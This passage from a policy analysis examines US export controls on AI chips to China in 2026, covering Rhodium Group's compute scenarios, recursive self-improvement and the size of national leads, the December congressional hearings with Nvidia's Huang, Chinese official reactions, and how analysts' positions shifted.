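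The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build one there and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct authority over remote use, but American officials can already inspect or switch off a data centre in Texas far more easily than one in Johor.

### Rhodium's scenarios

On 2 December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group published *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, which estimates how two policies would affect China's supply of computing power. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

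In the first scenario, President Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips, but only through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce strict limits on renting, stop much of the smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two endings, depending on how well China expands its own chip production. The numbers in brackets convert each ratio into Chinese computing power if the American total is 100.

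| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7 times (14) | 5 times (20) | 3 times (33) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times (8) | 17 times (6) | 5 times (20) |

Strict enforcement has a large effect by 2027 because it takes away chips that Chinese companies are already using or about to use. A government can end a rental contract in months, while a factory that might replace the lost chips takes years to build and longer to run well. If the American total is the same under both policies, China would have about 40 percent less computing power in 2027 than under the first policy. That is roughly consistent with Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's supply.

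By 2030 the result depends much more on Chinese factories. With strict enforcement the gap could be 17 times or 5 times, and officials deciding on rental licences have little influence over which. The case for restriction is therefore strong for 2027, but its success in 2030 depends on how far Chinese chips can replace the restricted ones, which is the question the substitution view raised.

#### Does denial speed up Chinese production?

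In the bracketed numbers, strong production adds 13 or 14 units to China's supply under either policy, and access to American cloud companies adds 13 or 14 units whether production is weak or strong. The match is only approximate because the ratios are rounded, but it is consistent with assuming that American policy has no effect on how fast Chinese production grows.

People who expect substitution reject that assumption. They think strict enforcement makes strong Chinese production more likely and access makes it less likely. In the extreme version of their view, the choice is between strict enforcement with strong production and access with weak production, and the gap in 2030 is 5 times in both cases. Strict enforcement would then have widened the United States' lead for only a few years, and China would have a chip industry that it otherwise would not have had.

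The two outcomes also differ in what Washington could do next. With access and weak production, China would rent about 14 of its 20 units from American companies, and the gap would rise to about 17 times if the United States cut off that supply. With strict enforcement and strong production, China would own nearly everything it used, so Washington would have little to cut off. The ability to cut off rented chips is the best argument for the transactional policy, although Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained on them.

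The extreme version is probably wrong. In 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government kept out most of the H20s and H200s that Washington was willing to sell, so it was protecting its chipmakers' home market regardless of American policy. The main limit on Huawei's output has been high-bandwidth memory, and extra demand would not quickly increase its supply. Some effect is still likely, because a company that loses access to rented Nvidia chips will order more from Huawei.

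The bill most relevant to 2030 is the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines. These are the most advanced of the deep ultraviolet chipmaking machines that SMIC relies on. McGuire expects Congress to pass the bill by the end of 2026. A ban would not remove the machines already in China, but it would make strong production harder.

Goujon and Reynolds think the most likely outcome lies between their scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of advisers will keep the United States from committing to either policy. Trump's comments on the dispute between Bessent and Commerce lend their forecast some support. He told reporters that one side wanted to be friendly with China, the other wanted a blow-up, and both views were "acceptable". In the middle case, China would continue to build its own industry while American companies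 lost much of the revenue.

### When AI speeds up AI research

People weigh the 2027 and 2030 columns differently, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group describes it as a spectrum. AI developers have used AI for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently. At the far end, which developers have not reached but may be approaching, models would build their successors with no human help.

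An older version of the argument held that the first country to reach human-level AI would win. CSIS describes strategic planners who thought that country would begin a "hundred-year dynasty", but that does not explain why a rival arriving eight months later could not catch up. Recursive self-improvement is one possible explanation. A developer whose models do research can run as many artificial researchers as it has chips for. They find better methods, which make the next model a better researcher, so a small lead grows before the rival arrives.

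Whether the lead grows depends on who gets the better methods. Suppose the leader starts with 12 times the rival's compute, as in Rhodium's strict case for 2027. Effective compute (hardware times efficiency) has been growing about 17-fold a year, according to the estimates used earlier for DeepSeek. Suppose AI research raises that to a hypothetical 100-fold.

| What happens over one year | Leader's growth | Rival's growth | Gap after the year | Rival's delay after the year |
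|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 17-fold | 17-fold | 12 times | 10.5 months |
| Speed-up, methods spread | 100-fold | 100-fold | 12 times | 6.5 months |
| Speed-up, leader keeps its methods | 100-fold | 17-fold | 71 times | 18 months |

If the new methods spread quickly, faster research shortens the lead, although more progress happens in each month of it. If the leader can keep the methods to itself, the gap widens every year and may never close. Faster research can therefore make export controls much more valuable or somewhat less valuable, depending as much on secrecy and security as on chips. If rivals steal the leader's methods or copy its models by distillation, the lead shortens just as it does when methods spread quickly.

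So far the evidence fits the first two rows better than the third. Chinese models were no further behind American ones in late 2026 than in previous years, although American developers had more compute and were already using AI in their research. Supporters of restriction can answer that a runaway lead would appear only once AI does most of the work, and that it would be too late to act once measurements showed it. That answer is reasonable, but it means no present measurement could prove them wrong.

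According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls want the United States to use its advantage in compute during the months before AI can fully improve itself, and fear that any delay will hand the lead to China. Huang and others who favour selling chips regard self-improvement as another step in the ordinary development of AI. If they are right, Huawei's growth and the years from 2030 onward matter most.

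Anthropic's side now also argues on safety grounds that developers may need to slow down while they work out how to control very capable systems, and that the United States can do so only if China slows down too. At the growth rate in the table's first row, widening the gap from 7-fold to 12-fold adds about two months to the lead. That is enough for some extra testing before a release, but not for a long pause. Controls may also make China less willing to agree to mutual limits, and such an agreement would be worth more than two extra months.

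### The hearings in December

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after members of the House had questioned him in private for nearly 12 hours. He said he had probably become aware around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips to China. In May 2025 he had said publicly that there was no evidence of diversion. He also told the committee that he had not known what Megaspeed was doing and could not answer for where his customers resold their chips.

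McGuire thought the most important purpose of the hearings was to find out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave no figure, so his testimony does not narrow the estimates of smuggling. The senators did establish that he no longer denies the smuggling.

The House members also interviewed Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had told them Teter was in charge of complying with the controls, but Teter "said, 'Well, it really wasn't him.'" Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, thought Nvidia's checks were those of a video-game chip company, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026).

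On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer and require customers to install software that tracks where its chips are. Grunewald and Fist had proposed location checks in 2025, and Nvidia is adopting them without waiting for a law, even though Chinese officials are suspicious of tracking.

Huang still argued that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market and that licensed sales preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them.

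Congress appears to agree with Amodei. McGuire expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year, including the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. He says the latter would now bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress's position is unlikely to change much when the Democrats take over the House in January, because Meeks, who is in line to chair the committee, criticised Nvidia as sharply as Mast did.

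### Chinese responses

China's Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the rule on renting, claiming that it interfered with normal trade and disrupted supply chains. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect.

*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". He blamed the cost of large training clusters, and named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck in making chips. This admission deserves some weight because a state newspaper has reason to play down the effect of American controls.

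The same commentators expected China to do well at making AI cheap and widely available. Ma Jihua, another telecoms analyst, said companies that had planned to run models on H200s would have to change their plans, and that a long halt in shipments could speed up their move to domestic chips. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could already handle many inference tasks. This fits Triolo's expectation that Chinese chips will run models while Nvidia chips do much of the training. But the November rule makes training on Nvidia chips harder, since many of those chips were rented.

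Tao also reports that SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10 percent in the year to September. That figure covers all of SMIC's chips, most of them much simpler than an AI processor, so it is weak evidence of how many Ascends Huawei can make.

The tone was sharper by early December, when Chinese experts warned in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) that more controls would backfire by hurting American companies and speeding up the development of Chinese alternatives. Milton Mueller, the US-based director of the Internet Governance Project, argues similarly in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers.

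Mueller adds that controls on chokepoints cannot work without drawing in ever more of the digital economy. The history since 2022 supports him. BIS started with chips and chipmaking machines, then added memory, foreign factories' customers and now data centres' tenants. But a widening control may be expensive but still useful. Mueller also points out that the Chinese government is discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips. This weakens his main argument, because if he is right, much of the push towards local suppliers comes from Beijing and would continue without American controls.

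### Who changed position

Few of the analysts have switched views. More often they have kept their view but dropped a claim that once supported it, or shifted their support to a different kind of control.

| Who | Earlier position | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | No evidence of diversion (May 2025) | Some smuggling likely, but controls still help Huawei (December) |
| SemiAnalysis | China wins in the long term because of the restrictions (Dylan Patel, early 2025) | Keep renting legal, restrict equipment, limit chips by country (November) |
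| Rhodium Group | Efficiency does not replace compute, but the controls have serious gaps (February 2025) | Close the gaps first; the result in 2030 depends on Chinese production (December) |
| McGuire | Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips (December 2025) | The urgent problem is American chips reaching China (December) |
| Triolo | The controls speed up Chinese alternatives | They stopped China from matching Nvidia's chips, but whole systems matter more |
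| Amodei | DeepSeek makes the controls more important (January 2025) | Sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment (December) |

SemiAnalysis has the most complicated record. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, published on 12 November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) called themselves "strong believers in some restrictions" and preferred the approach of Biden's diffusion rule and tighter limits on equipment. They opposed a ban on renting. They argued that when Chinese developers rent chips abroad, American companies earn the profits, the United States can monitor the developers and cut them off, and China has slightly less reason to use its own chips. They added that American start-ups benefit from the research Chinese developers publish, and that a harsh law would endanger Nvidia's Chinese suppliers and engineers.

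This is consistent with Patel's forecast that China would win because of the restrictions, although it sounds like a reversal. He had made an exception in case AI did something decisive first, and many people now think that more likely. His preference for controls on equipment over controls on renting also fits the forecast, since China would need equipment to win in the long term. Three weeks later, Nanos, Patel and their co-authors wrote that "the status quo is not coming back". This was a prediction about Washington and doesn't show that they had come to like the new rule.

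Rhodium Group has changed its emphasis several times without taking a side. In early 2025, after DeepSeek's success, it was testing the assumptions behind the controls. Its *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from August 2026, argued that the United States needs a coalition of allies because it cannot match China's scale alone, given China's protected market and huge production capacity. By December, the group believed that any coherent policy, including a friendly one, required ending smuggling and unregulated renting.

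CNAS, the Washington think tank, has published two papers that treat leaks in the controls as a serious problem but draw opposite lessons from them. *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race* (2024) argued that smuggling, redesigned Nvidia chips and Chinese investment had already exposed weaknesses in the controls, and that a strategy based on control would put the United States at a disadvantage. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist examined the same smuggling for CNAS and recommended stronger enforcement. The papers have different authors, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that CNAS changed its mind.

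Neither McGuire nor David Feith has changed his view of the controls. McGuire's forecasts of Huawei's output were too low, and in December 2026 he wrote mainly about diverted American chips, which his comparison of Huawei and Nvidia a year earlier did not include. Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and thinks they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027, but reported delays to Nvidia's Rubin Ultra make the 2027 figure doubtful.

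Brookings wrote in June 2026 that American companies had no prospect of regaining their place in China's market. H200 sales to China began weeks later, and that judgment looked premature until Nvidia stopped the sales in November.

The Trump administration changed its position more than any of the analysts did. In May 2025 it gave up limits on countries such as Malaysia, and its AI adviser cited Malaysia's supposed turn to Huawei as the reason. In November 2026 it required export licences for Malaysia. Koren attributes the change to Nvidia's loss of credibility, because the company and Huang had been the main advocates of selling chips to China as a strategy. If she is right, new evidence about Chinese chip production had little to do with the change.

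The people who support renting have also changed. In 2025 Heim, who opposed selling the H20, recommended renting as the safer alternative. By late 2026 McGuire was calling it "a major loophole", and its defenders were those who worried that the controls were going too far.
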